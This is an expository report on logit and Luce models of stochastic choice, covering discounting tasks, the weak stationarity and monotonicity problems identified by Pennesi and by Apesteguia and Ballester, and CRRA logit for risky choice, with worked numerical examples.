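# Logit Models of Choice over Time, Risk and Ambiguity, and What It Takes for One Model to Cover All Three

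## Choice probabilities, the logit rule and its precision parameter

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Someone who takes $10 today over $15 in a year may choose the $15 when asked again ten minutes later. Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, reports that a substantial share of choices reverse, whether the two trials are minutes or days apart. A theory in which each person has a fixed, strict ranking of options and always takes the top one cannot explain these reversals. Economists and psychologists therefore describe choice by probabilities, and they most often use the logit rule to calculate these from the values of the options. The rule is also called multinomial logit, softmax and the Luce model. Train (2003), in *Logit*, calls it by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice among discrete options. Researchers apply it to delayed rewards,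 lotteries and bets with unknown odds, usually with a separate model for each.

### From values to probabilities

A stochastic choice rule gives the probability of choosing each option from every set of options (a menu). This definition alone rules out almost nothing, because the probabilities in one menu need not be related to those in another. Two options can be compared by their odds. If a person picks a three times as often as b, the odds of a against b are 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Log-odds of zero mean that the two are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that a is more likely.

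The logit rule ties log-odds to values. Write u(a) for the value, or utility, of option a. Then

log-odds of a against b = λ × [u(a) − u(b)],

where λ, the precision parameter, governs how strongly differences in value affect choice. Because the probabilities in a menu must add up to one, this is the same as

P(a | A) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

with the sum running over every option b in the menu A.

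In a choice between $20 and $10, with utility equal to dollars and λ at 0.1 per dollar, the log-odds of taking the $20 are 0.1 × 10 = 1. The odds are therefore e, about 2.72, and the probability is 2.72/3.72, or 73.1%. The probability would be 50% if λ were zero, whatever the amounts, and 99.3% in this example if λ were 0.5 per dollar.

Adding a third option of $15, with λ back at 0.1, changes the probabilities to 50.6% for $20, 30.7% for $15 and 18.6% for $10. Both original options are less likely to be chosen than before, but $20 is still 2.72 times as likely as $10. The relative probability of two options does not depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

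### Two ways to derive the formula

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit formula from IIA. Suppose that IIA holds and that each option in every pair has a positive probability of being chosen. Choose any option r as a reference, and let v(a) be the log-odds of a against r. In a menu that contains a, b and r, the odds of a against r are exp(v(a)) and those of b against r are exp(v(b)), so the odds of a against b are exp(v(a) − v(b)). By IIA, those odds are the same in every other menu that contains a and b. Because the probabilities must sum to one, they follow the logit formula, with v in place of λu. The function v is unique up to an additive constant (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*).

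The theorem allows v to be any function. IIA alone therefore gives no reason to think that v increases linearly with money or falls in some particular way with delay.

IIA also faces a well-known objection. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. IIA keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one, and since the two buses are equally attractive, all three probabilities become one third. The probability of driving falls from a half to a third, even though the commuter has no new way to travel. As Rodríguez remarks, whether the other options really are irrelevant depends very much on the nature of the choices. The assumption is easier to accept for a few clearly distinct sums of money than for near-duplicates.

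The other classical derivation assumes that a person chooses the option with the highest total u(a) + ε(a), where u(a) is the option's utility and ε(a) is a random shock, independent across options. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative probability in standard form is exp(−exp(−t)), the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, which gives the logit formula for two options. The result extends to larger menus because the highest of several Gumbel-distributed totals is itself Gumbel-distributed, so a choice among five options reduces to a comparison of one option with the best of the other four. Normally distributed shocks lead instead to the probit model, which has no such simple formula. Train credits A. A. J. Marley with showing that Gumbel shocks lead to the logit formula, and Daniel McFadden with showing the converse in 1974, that the logit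 formula requires shocks of this kind.

On this reading, λ is inversely proportional to the spread of the shocks, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/λ. If λ is 0.1 per dollar, the shock to each option has a standard deviation of about $13, so it is less surprising that the $10 is chosen more than a quarter of the time.

Economists have since derived logit-type choice from other assumptions. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived it from a person who optimally weighs the value of information about the options against its cost. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) derives mixtures of logit rules by requiring consistent behaviour across separate decisions.

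### What λ measures, and in what unit

Utility enters the formula only through the product λu, so doubling every utility and halving λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that choice data can therefore identify only the product of the scale parameter and the utility coefficients, so analysts commonly set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients. A λ of 0.1 per dollar and a λ of 0.001 per cent describe the same person. That conversion is easy, but with a curved utility function λ is measured per unit of utility, and the unit depends on the analyst's formula, so a reported λ means little without the utility function that goes with it.

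Logit choice probabilities depend on the size of utility differences as well as the ranking of options. In the deterministic theory, people always take the best option, so only the ranking matters and any increasing transformation of u predicts the same choices. For example, dollars and the square root of dollars both rank $20 above $10 and $110 above $100, but they give different logit probabilities. Suppose λ is set separately for each utility function so that $20 is chosen over $10 with probability 73.1%. If utility is dollars, $110 is also chosen over $100 with probability 73.1%, because the gap is again ten. If utility is the square root of dollars, the gap between $110 and $100 is about three eighths of the gap between $20 and $10, and the probability is 59.2%.

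Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat this dependence as a source of information. In their example, a person chooses one of four QR codes and receives one euro for each black square in it. The codes contain 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares. With unlimited time, he counts the squares and always picks the last code, so an observer learns his ranking but not how much he prefers one code to another. With a few seconds, he can sample only a handful of squares from each code, and he makes mistakes. These mistakes are rarer when the gap between two codes is larger, so error rates partly reveal the strength of his preference. In their version of the formula, a noise parameter, the reciprocal of λ as used here, varies with the time available.

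The inference relies on the assumption that the gap in value determines how hard a comparison is. With λ = 0.1 per dollar, the logit rule puts the probability of choosing $10.01 over $10 within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%, though few people would probably turn down the extra cent when they see the two amounts side by side. Conversely, two insurance contracts may differ greatly in value and still be hard to compare. Sandomirskiy and colleagues defend smooth choice probabilities by arguing that people do not always choose the better action, especially when the difference is minuscule. That is plausible for options that take some effort to evaluate, but much less so for plain sums of money.

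### Delayed, risky and ambiguous options

To apply the rule, an analyst needs a value for each option, and each of the three domains has its own standard way of computing one. Suppose the alternative is always $10 now, for certain, and for the moment let utility equal dollars.

Models of choice over delayed rewards usually use discounted utility. A payment of m after t periods has the value δ^t × u(m), where the discount factor δ lies between zero and one, and the value of a stream of payments is the sum of these values. If u(m) = m and δ is 0.8 per year, $15 in one year has a value of 12. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, write the discount factor as 1/(1 + ω), where ω is delay aversion, so a δ of 0.8 corresponds to an ω of 0.25.

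A lottery has known probabilities, and the standard way to value it is by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of $15, otherwise nothing, is again worth 12. The curvature of u represents risk aversion. In the family with constant relative risk aversion, u(m) = m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), except at ω = 1, where u(m) = ln(m). Utility is linear at ω = 0 and becomes more curved as ω rises.

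Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown, and the option is an act, which describes what the person receives in each possible state of the world. For example, an act might pay $15 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, when 80 of the urn's 100 balls are red and the other 20 are red or black in an unknown mix. One standard valuation, maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, computes the act's expected utility under every probability the person considers possible and keeps the lowest. The lowest probability of red here is 0.8, so this act is also worth 12.

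With λ = 0.1 per dollar, each of these options has log-odds of 0.2 against the sure $10, so the person chooses it over the $10 with probability 55.0%. The three probabilities are equal because the example assumes that the person has the same λ and the same utility scale in all three choices. Discounted utility, expected utility and the maxmin rule do not require the probabilities to be equal.

### Where the randomness enters

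Logit adds a random shock to utility, so choice probabilities depend on differences in value. An analyst can instead multiply value by a positive random shock. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the logarithm of the shock has a Gumbel distribution, the logit formula applies to the logarithm of value. The log-odds are then λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two values. With λ = 1, choice probabilities are proportional to value, so $20 is chosen over $10 with probability two thirds, and so is $200 over $100. With an additive shock and λ = 0.1 per dollar, $200 is almost certain to be chosen over $100.

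Measuring money in cents instead of dollars doesn't change the choice probabilities in the ratio form, but adding $100 to both options moves the odds closer to even. The added $100 has no effect in the difference form, though λ must be rescaled when the unit changes. The ratio form also requires positive values. Both forms satisfy IIA, so Luce's theorem can't be used to choose between them.

In a random parameter model, the taste itself is random. Each choice has its own draw of the preference parameter, say ω, and the person takes whichever option is best under that draw. Apesteguia and Ballester use a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against a sure $5. With constant relative risk aversion, the gamble is better for ω below about 0.19, and the $5 is better above that. If the draws follow a logistic distribution centred on 0.5, with a precision of 5 per unit of ω,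 the log-odds of choosing the gamble are 5 × (0.19 − 0.5) = −1.55, a probability of 17.5%. The formula resembles logit, but it uses the distance between the person's typical ω and the switching point instead of the difference in utility.

As a result, no draw of ω makes $10 better than $20, so a random parameter model gives the larger sum a probability of 100%, compared with 73.1% in the logit example. This certainty seems right for two amounts on a screen, but it is a drawback where people sometimes pick the plainly worse option, because the analyst then has to add another source of error.

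The choice between these models also affects whether a higher aversion parameter always makes the option it counts against less likely to be chosen. Call two options x and y ordered if, whenever someone with a given level of aversion prefers y, everyone with a higher level prefers it too. The gamble and the sure $5 are ordered in this sense. A model is monotone if, for ordered options, raising the aversion parameter always lowers the probability of choosing x. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that random parameter models are always monotone, because a higher typical ω leaves less of the distribution below the switching point. A model with additive shocks is monotone exactly when the utility of x minus that of y keeps falling as ω rises. The ordering guarantees only that this difference does not turn positive again after it has become negative, and with the standard utility functions for risk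 and delay it often shrinks back towards zero. *Random discounted expected utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) extends the random parameter approach to risk and time together.

### One person's variability and differences between people

If 55% of a sample chooses the delayed $15, each person may be choosing it with probability 55%, or 55% of people may always choose it and the rest never. Distinguishing these cases requires asking each person more than once. If each person chooses afresh with probability 55%, about half of them (49.5%) will switch between two trials, whereas nobody will switch if preferences are fixed. Strzalecki's reversals within minutes show that fixed preferences are not the whole explanation, though people may also differ substantially. Random parameter models can represent either case, depending on whether the parameter varies between choices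 or only between people.

The distinction matters for IIA too. Random coefficients logit, the rule that Sandomirskiy and colleagues study, averages logit rules over a distribution of coefficients, and the average need not be a logit rule itself. Suppose half of a population chooses at random (λ = 0) and the other half has a λ so high that it practically always takes the largest sum. Offered $20 or $10, the population takes the $20 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a second $10 option is added, the shares become two thirds, one sixth and one sixth, and the odds of $20 against the original $10 rise to 4 to 1. An analyst who had only the pooled frequencies would find a violation of IIA, although each person satisfies it.

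## Logit models of delayed rewards

In a delay-discounting task, people choose repeatedly between a smaller reward that comes sooner and a larger one that comes later. One of the most common versions is a questionnaire by Kirby and colleagues. Each of its 27 items offers a choice between one amount today, from $11 to $80, and a larger amount, from $25 to $85, after 7 to 186 days. Researchers use the answers to measure impatience, which they relate to addiction, educational achievement and brain activity. Because the answers are rarely perfectly consistent, estimating impatience from them requires both a discount function, which gives the value today of a delayed reward, and a choice formula, which converts these values into the probability of choosing each reward.

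### Fitting a discounting task

The discount function D(t) is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes after a delay t. Under geometric discounting it is δ^t, so each further period removes the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting uses D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience and the proportion lost per period shrinks as the delay grows. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = bδ^t for all later dates, so a present-bias factor b below one reduces the value of every delayed reward. The last two can explain what psychologists call the common difference effect, where someone takes $100 today over $120 in a year but prefers $120 in two years to $100 in one. Geometric discounting rules this out for anyone who always takes the better option.

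Suppose a person waits 30 days for $30 instead of taking $20 today, but takes the $20 when the $30 is 90 days away. If utility equals dollars, k is 0.01 per day and λ is 0.2 per dollar, the $30 is worth $23.08 with the shorter delay and $15.79 with the longer one. The logit formula then gives the two answers probabilities of 64.9% and 69.9%. Their product, 0.45, is the likelihood of the pair. Raising k to 0.05 lowers the likelihood to 0.16. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the k and λ that together make the whole set of answers most probable.

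In this example, any k between 0.0056 and 0.0167 gives both chosen options the higher value, and for such a k a higher λ always raises the likelihood. The data therefore can't determine a best λ or a single k within that range. This happens easily when each person makes only a few choices. In *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, with seven choices per person, the fit failed to converge for seven participants, and perfectly consistent answers are one possible reason. Hierarchical Bayesian methods reduce the problem by estimating everyone's parameters together, on the assumption that they come from a common distribution.

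Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly combine the hyperbolic function with a logit rule on value differences. *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* (2026) applies this combination to 24,277 choices using a hierarchical model, and does not compare other functional forms. *Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* (2025) uses the same two formulas to study people whose income had fallen. The task in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* (2024) has 51 choices, each between an amount from $10 to $34 today and $25, $30 or $35 after 1 to 180 days.

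The number and choice of items affect how reliable the estimates are. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, simulated answers using parameter values fitted to real participants, then fitted the models to the simulated answers. With the 27-item questionnaire, the true and recovered parameters of the geometric and hyperbolic models correlated at only 0.33 to 0.51. With 380 choices, the correlations were 0.85 to 0.98. In a third experiment, each person answered three sets of items, each designed to bring out a different effect. The hyperbolic k from one set clearly correlated with the k from another in only one of the three pairs of sets, and the same was true of the precision parameter.

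Kvam, Sokratous and colleagues (2025) were more positive about the same questionnaire in *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models*. They found that both Bayesian estimation and a neural network trained on simulated participants recovered the hyperbolic model's parameters well. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because they drew their simulated participants from a very wide range of discount rates, and it is easier to tell extremely patient people from extremely impatient ones than to rank ordinary participants.

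Identifying the right discount function from 27 answers is harder still. When data came from one of three candidate models, Kvam and colleagues' network identified the right model about 70% of the time. Standard measures of fit did so 37% to 51% of the time, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. *Theory as data compression* (2026) demonstrates that discount functions with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in the range of patterns they can produce, so counting parameters doesn't settle such comparisons either.

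Response times provide some of the missing information, since people tend to take longer to choose when two options are close in value. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. Fitting this model to choices alone is equivalent to ordinary logit estimation, which mispredicted 7.5% of held-out intertemporal choices. Adding response times lowered the error rate to 6.3%.

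### Differences or ratios of discounted utility

The choice formula gets much less attention than the discount function. Kvam and colleagues remark that researchers often expect it to make little difference to a study's conclusions, although it can change which model wins a comparison. For a reward x after a delay t and a reward y after a delay s, the discounted logit is

log-odds of (x, t) against (y, s) = λ × [D(t)u(x) − D(s)u(y)].

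The alternative is the discounted Luce rule, in which choice probabilities are proportional to discounted utilities:

P((x, t) against (y, s)) = D(t)u(x) / [D(t)u(x) + D(s)u(y)].

These models apply the difference and ratio forms from the previous section to discounted utility. Applied researchers often add a precision parameter to the Luce rule by raising both discounted utilities to a power λ.

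Researchers have long used both formulas. Pennesi (2021), in *Intertemporal discrete choice*, lists Chabris and colleagues (2008), Louie and Glimcher (2010) and Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010) among those who used the discounted logit. Harrison, Lau and Williams (2002), Andersen and colleagues (2008), Meier and Sprenger (2010, 2015) and Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2015) used the discounted Luce rule. Pennesi complains that applied work often doesn't justify choosing one formula over the other.

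Readers can tell which rule a study used only from its formula, because the names can mislead. Luce's theorem covers both formulas, so psychologists sometimes credit him with the difference form. For example, the "Luce choice rule" in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* is what this report calls the discounted logit.

### Delaying both rewards equally

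In the earlier choice between $20 and $10, a λ of 0.1 per dollar gives the $20 a probability of 73.1% if both rewards are immediate. If both are delayed until the discount factor is 0.5, their discounted values are $10 and $5, the log-odds fall from 1 to 0.5, and the probability falls to 62.2%. The discounted Luce rule with λ = 1 gives the $20 a probability of 66.7% at both dates, because the discount factor cancels out of the ratio.

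The discounted Luce rule satisfies a property that Pennesi calls weak stationarity. Under this property, delaying every option in a menu by the same amount does not change the relative choice probability of two rewards that arrive on the same date. Because the condition covers only rewards that arrive together, it does not restrict how people trade money against time. Full stationarity also requires this invariance for rewards with different dates. The discounted Luce rule satisfies full stationarity when discounting is geometric, while the discounted logit violates even weak stationarity unless there is no discounting.

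With a long enough delay, the discounted logit predicts close to a 50-50 choice between any two rewards that arrive on the same date. A related problem arises when only one reward is delayed. In the example, as the delay to the $20 grows without limit while the $10 remains immediate, the log-odds of choosing the $20 approach −1, so the person would still choose it 26.9% of the time. Pennesi (2016), in an earlier version of *Intertemporal discrete choice*, finds this paradoxical. But the same λ also gives a 26.9% chance of choosing nothing over an immediate $10, so part of the problem is that the additive error is large compared with the rewards.

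The shrinking log-odds can also look like present bias. Suppose δ is 0.8 per year, λ is 0.1 per dollar, and a person chooses between $100 today and $110 in a year. The discounted values are 100 and 88, and the person chooses the $100 with probability 76.9%. If both payments are delayed by three years, that probability falls to 64.9%. An analyst who saw only the choices might conclude that the person overweights the present, even though discounting is geometric in both cases.

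Under geometric discounting, delaying both rewards by r periods multiplies the log-odds by δ^r, which brings them closer to zero but never changes their sign. A person who chooses the earlier sum more than half the time will therefore still do so after the delay. The discounted logit needs a non-geometric discount function to reproduce a majority that switches from the $100 to the larger sum. If people already choose the later reward more than half the time, the model predicts that delaying both rewards makes them choose it less often, which is the opposite of present bias.

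### What weakly stationary data do to the estimates

Suppose that people choose between two rewards with the same relative probability whether both arrive on one date or both arrive on another. Pennesi proves that, when the rewards differ in utility, the discounted logit can fit this pattern only if its discount function is constant between the two dates.

The log-odds of x against y are λD(t)[u(x) − u(y)] at date t and λD(t + r)[u(x) − u(y)] at the later date t + r. If these are equal and neither λ nor the utility difference is zero, then D(t) must equal D(t + r). Since a discount function never rises, it must be constant between the two dates. A geometric or hyperbolic function that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere, so the estimate must be δ = 1 or k = 0, which means no discounting. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting still allows some discounting if both dates lie in the future,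 since b can be below one while δ equals one.

Data that come close to weak stationarity have a milder effect. In the running example, the log-odds of choosing $20 over $10 are 1 when both are immediate. If delaying both rewards by one year reduces the odds by a factor of at most 1.1, the discounted logit can match this only with a δ of at least 0.9. The person may discount much more heavily than that, because the odds between same-date rewards need not contain any information about patience.

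Pennesi also shows that weak stationarity, together with three other conditions, characterizes the discounted Luce rule. The other conditions are IIA and two technical ones: every option has a positive probability of being chosen, and delaying a reward never makes it more likely to be chosen. All four conditions hold exactly when choice probabilities are proportional to D(t)v(x), for some positive function v and a discount function D.

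If choice probabilities are positive and satisfy IIA, they are proportional to weights w(x, t), one for each dated reward. The ratio w(x, t)/w(x, 0) is the fraction of its weight that reward x keeps after a delay of t. Weak stationarity requires w(x, t)/w(y, t) to equal w(x, 0)/w(y, 0), so this fraction is the same for every reward. It is the discount function D(t), and the last condition stops it from rising with delay.

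The theorem requires only that v be positive. Setting v(x) equal to the reward in dollars, as in the 66.7% example, is an extra assumption. One could instead set v(x) = exp(λx). The log-odds of $20 against $10 on the same date are then 10λ, as in the ordinary logit rule without delay, but they are the same at every date. So weak stationarity rules out delay changing the odds between rewards that arrive together, but it doesn't require the odds between two sums to depend on their ratio.

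### The same choices under both rules

Pennesi tested how much the choice of rule affects estimates by reanalysing data from Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, who had asked people in Vietnam to choose between a sum now and a larger one three days to three months later. The sums ranged from 30,000 to 300,000 dong, and the data contain 5,340 observations. He fitted both rules by nonlinear least squares rather than maximum likelihood. This method chooses the parameters that minimise the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and actual choices.

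With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the discounted logit gave δ = 0.99 per day and b = 0.644, and the discounted Luce rule gave δ = 0.98 and b = 0.529. With the unrounded daily rates of 0.008 and 0.013, 100,000 dong in 30 days is worth about 51,000 today under the logit estimates but about 36,000 under the Luce estimates. The discounted logit also implied more patience with purely geometric discounting (a daily rate of 0.021 against 0.025) and with hyperbolic discounting (0.046 against 0.076).

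Pennesi suggests that the structure of the discounted logit may be responsible, since it pushes estimates towards patience when choices are close to weakly stationary. The data can't confirm this. Every question paired an immediate reward with a delayed one, so no one chose between two rewards on the same date, and the theorem doesn't constrain the fit. He also gave the discounted logit a free precision parameter but fixed λ at one in the discounted Luce rule, and that restriction may explain some of the gap in patience. The Luce rule fitted slightly better despite having one parameter fewer, with an adjusted R² of 0.535 against 0.522, but the margin is too small to decide which estimate of patience to believe.

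### When more delay aversion makes waiting more likely

The discounted logit has a second problem, which doesn't depend on weak stationarity. It can fail to be monotone, so that raising the delay-aversion parameter ω makes people more likely to choose the later option. Apesteguia and Ballester illustrate this with two income streams that both pay $15,000 a year. Stream x pays $21,000 in year 10, and stream y pays $20,000 in year 5. The common income cancels out of the difference, which leaves an extra $6,000 in year 10 against an extra $5,000 in year 5. With linear utility and a discount factor of 1/(1 + ω), the value of x minus the value of y is

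6,000/(1 + ω)^10 − 5,000/(1 + ω)^5.

This difference is positive for small ω and reaches zero at about 0.04, where the two streams are equally good. It is most negative at about 0.19. As ω rises further, both extra payments become nearly worthless today, and the difference returns towards zero. With λ = 0.001 per dollar, the probability of choosing the later payment falls from 73.1% without discounting to 26.1% at ω = 0.19, then rises to 36.5% at ω = 0.5 and 46.2% at ω = 1.

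An analyst who observes a probability of 36.5% therefore can't tell a moderately impatient person from an extremely impatient one. If someone almost never waits, the estimate of ω from this pair can't be much above 0.19, because a higher ω would predict more waiting.

The discounted Luce rule avoids the problem for pairs of single dated rewards, because the log-odds of the later reward contain the term −λ(t − s) ln(1 + ω), which keeps falling as ω rises. The rule can still fail for payment streams. Pennesi compares a stream of 2, 0, 0 and 1 with one of 1, 2, 0 and 0. The second appeals more to patient people, yet the Luce probability of choosing the first falls from 53% at δ = 0.4 to 49% at δ = 0.8, then rises to almost 50% at δ = 0.99. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Time Preferences*, prove that ratio models can fail in this way even when the earlier payment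 is immediate.

The failure of the discounted logit hardly matters in ordinary discounting tasks. If the smaller reward is immediate, its value doesn't depend on ω. The value of the later reward keeps falling as ω rises, so the probability of waiting falls too. This applies to the experiments of Chabris and colleagues and of Tanaka and colleagues, and to the 27-item questionnaire.

When both rewards are delayed, the turning point can still be far beyond realistic levels of impatience. Andersen and colleagues, who estimated risk and time preferences jointly, offered 253 Danes choices between 3,000 kroner in one month and larger sums later. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated that the lowest turning point in these tasks is an annual discount rate of 425%, for 3,313 kroner in 25 months. They then fitted the time choices separately from the risk choices, with linear utility. The discounted logit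 gave an ω of 0.27 and a random parameter model gave 0.26, a difference well within sampling error.

The two models gave nearly identical estimates of patience but accounted quite differently for the inconsistency in people's choices. Both included a tremble, the probability that a person picks the opposite of the option the model selects. This probability was 22.8% in the logit fit and 6.4% in the random parameter fit.

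But if the earlier Danish payment came after five years instead of one month, with the same two-year gap between payments, the turning point would drop to 0.24, just below the estimated average. This might affect the many economic models of long-run decisions about work, health and having children that apply a logit rule to differences in discounted value. Separately, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that choice data alone do not identify such models, even with geometric discounting.

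### When weak stationarity is reasonable

Whether the discounted logit treats same-date rewards incorrectly depends on the source of the randomness in choices. Pennesi's main case is a population in which each person has fixed preferences that the analyst can't see. Anyone who prefers a concert ticket to a restaurant meal today will also prefer the ticket when both are a year away, since the same discount factor multiplies both utilities. The same share of people will therefore choose the ticket at both dates, however much their discount factors vary.

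Weak stationarity is also plausible for a single person who is unsure what the rewards are worth. If the noise is in how the person values the ticket and the meal, it is discounted along with the utility, and the discounted value of the ticket is D(t)[u(x) + ε(x)]. A longer delay shrinks the difference in utility and the noise in the same proportion, so it doesn't make mistakes more common.

Noise in the discount factor doesn't violate weak stationarity either, because the discount factor doesn't affect choices between rewards received on the same date. But it can produce reversals over time that resemble present bias. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) generates such reversals without quasi-hyperbolic discounting, using a discount factor that is sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.9.

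The discounted logit adds noise of a fixed size after discounting, D(t)u(x) + ε. This is sensible if errors arise when a person compares the final values or carries out the choice. People might also take less care over rewards that hardly matter to them today. In either case we should expect more mistakes about distant rewards, and weak stationarity would be the wrong requirement. Log-odds shrink in the same way when a low probability, instead of a delay, scales down the values.

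Pennesi's 2016 paper cites housing markets in Britain and Singapore as evidence that people do not choose almost at random between very distant outcomes, since buyers there seem to take account of benefits more than a century away. This is weak evidence against the discounted logit, because a house is worth so much that even a heavily discounted difference in value may be large compared with the noise.

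Weak stationarity does not imply the discounted Luce rule, which also requires IIA. The best argument for weak stationarity appeals to a population of people with fixed but different preferences, but such a population will generally violate IIA, another of Pennesi's conditions. Random parameter models, in which the larger of two same-date sums is always chosen, satisfy weak stationarity without being Luce rules. In two sets of experimental data, Apesteguia and colleagues found that their random parameter model fitted better overall than models with additive shocks, which gave implausible estimates for some participants.

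A direct test would ask people to choose between two rewards on the same date, then repeat the question with both rewards delayed. Standard price lists leave these pairs out because the choice between $20 and $10 on the same day is obvious. Rewards that are hard to compare, such as the ticket and the meal, would be more informative.

The comparison of 11 models by Ballard and colleagues comes closest to indirect evidence. One model had the best predictive score in two of their three data sets and the second best in the other. It subtracts a penalty for waiting from the utility of the money instead of multiplying by a discount factor. With a logit rule, the penalty cancels whenever two rewards arrive together, so the model satisfies weak stationarity. It is a discounted Luce rule in Pennesi's general sense, with v an exponential function of utility. On the 27-item questionnaire it scored 2,819,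 against 3,139 for the hyperbolic discounted logit (lower is better).

Its success probably comes more from how it treats the size of the rewards than from how it treats their dates. People become more willing to wait when both sums grow by the same factor, which psychologists call the magnitude effect. A larger gap in money can outweigh a penalty for waiting that doesn't depend on the amounts. With utility equal to dollars, multiplying both sums by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten in the discounted logit and leaves them unchanged in the Luce rule, so larger sums can't turn a preference for the earlier sum into a preference for the later one in either model.

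## Logit models of risky choice

Logit models of risky choice have the same structure as the discounted logit, with expected utility in place of discounted utility. For two lotteries x and y,

log-odds of x against y = λ × [EU(x) − EU(y)],

where EU is expected utility. Most applied work uses the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), so the analyst estimates only ω and λ.

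John Hey and Chris Orme helped popularise this approach in 1994. After comparing expected utility with several of its rivals, they concluded that "Expected utility plus noise" described behaviour reasonably well, and suggested that economists should think harder about the noise. They used normally distributed shocks, while other researchers use the Gumbel shocks that lead to the logit formula.

Much of the data comes from price lists like the one Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each row offers a safer and a riskier lottery with the same probability p of the higher prize, and p rises from row to row. Andersen and colleagues used this format in the Danish study that also measured time preferences. In one of their lists, the riskier lottery pays 3,850 or 100 kroner and the safer one pays 2,000 or 1,600 kroner. A risk-neutral person should switch to the riskier lottery between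 p = 0.4 and p = 0.5, while someone with ω = 1 should switch between p = 0.8 and p = 0.9. The logit formula allows for people who switch back and forth, or who choose a certain 2,000 kroner over a certain 3,850 in the last row.

### What the formula assumes about one person

In *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, Dagsvik (2006) works out which choice frequencies are consistent with this formula. Since IIA alone doesn't restrict how people value lotteries, Dagsvik adds a continuity condition and a condition called strong independence. Strong independence requires that if a person chooses x over y at least as often as x′ over y′, this remains true when all four lotteries are mixed with the same fifth lottery in the same proportion. Choices satisfy IIA and these two conditions exactly when they follow the logit rule on expected utility.

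Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference in their expected utilities, and therefore the log-odds, by the weight left on the original two. Suppose a person chooses a sure $5 over a gamble with log-odds of 1.12, a probability of 75.5%. If the chosen option is carried out with only a 10% chance, and the person gets $1 otherwise, the log-odds fall to 0.112 and the probability to 52.8%. Low probabilities pull choices towards 50-50, just as long delays do in the discounted logit. In the common ratio effect, people who prefer the safer of two lotteries switch to the riskier one when both winning probabilities fall by the same factor. The model can produce a shift that looks similar, but it can't explain a majority that switches, because the log-odds never change sign.

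A weaker independence condition requires only that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which of the two is chosen more often. The log-odds of choosing one lottery over the other then equal the difference between their values of h(EU), where EU is expected utility and h can be any increasing function.

Dagsvik also requires that if one pair of lotteries produces a higher choice probability than another, it still does so when every prize is multiplied by the same factor. Together with the conditions for logit on expected utility, this implies that utility is a power function or a logarithm of money, which is the CRRA family.

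These conditions concern one person's choices and do not restrict how λ varies between people with different levels of risk aversion. Most problems with the CRRA logit arise when analysts compare such people.

### How more risk aversion can mean more gambling

Apesteguia and Ballester's gamble pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure $5. The two options are equally good when ω is about 0.19. With λ = 1, the logit rule gives the following probabilities.

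| ω | Expected utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Utility of $60 minus utility of $1 | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 59.0 | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 13.5 | 24.5% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 7.13 | 22.0% |
| 1 | −1.20 | 4.09 | 23.1% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.98 | 33.1% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.25 | 44.4% |

Above ω = 0.75, more risk-averse people choose the gamble more often. A person with ω = 0.5 and one with ω = 1.15 both choose it with probability 24.5%, so this probability alone can't distinguish them.

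The higher probabilities come from a change in the unit of utility, not from a weaker dislike of the gamble. Someone with ω = 0.75 would exchange the gamble for a sure $1.93, while someone with ω = 2 would accept $1.11. Under the CRRA formula, the gap between the utilities of $60 and $1 shrinks from 59 to 0.25 as ω rises from 0 to 5, but the standard deviation of each shock stays at 1.28. Eventually the shocks are much larger than any difference in utility between the options.

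How utility differences behave as ω grows is partly a matter of convention. As Keffert and Schweizer (2024) note in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, multiplying u by any positive function of ω can completely change this behavior without changing anyone's preferences.

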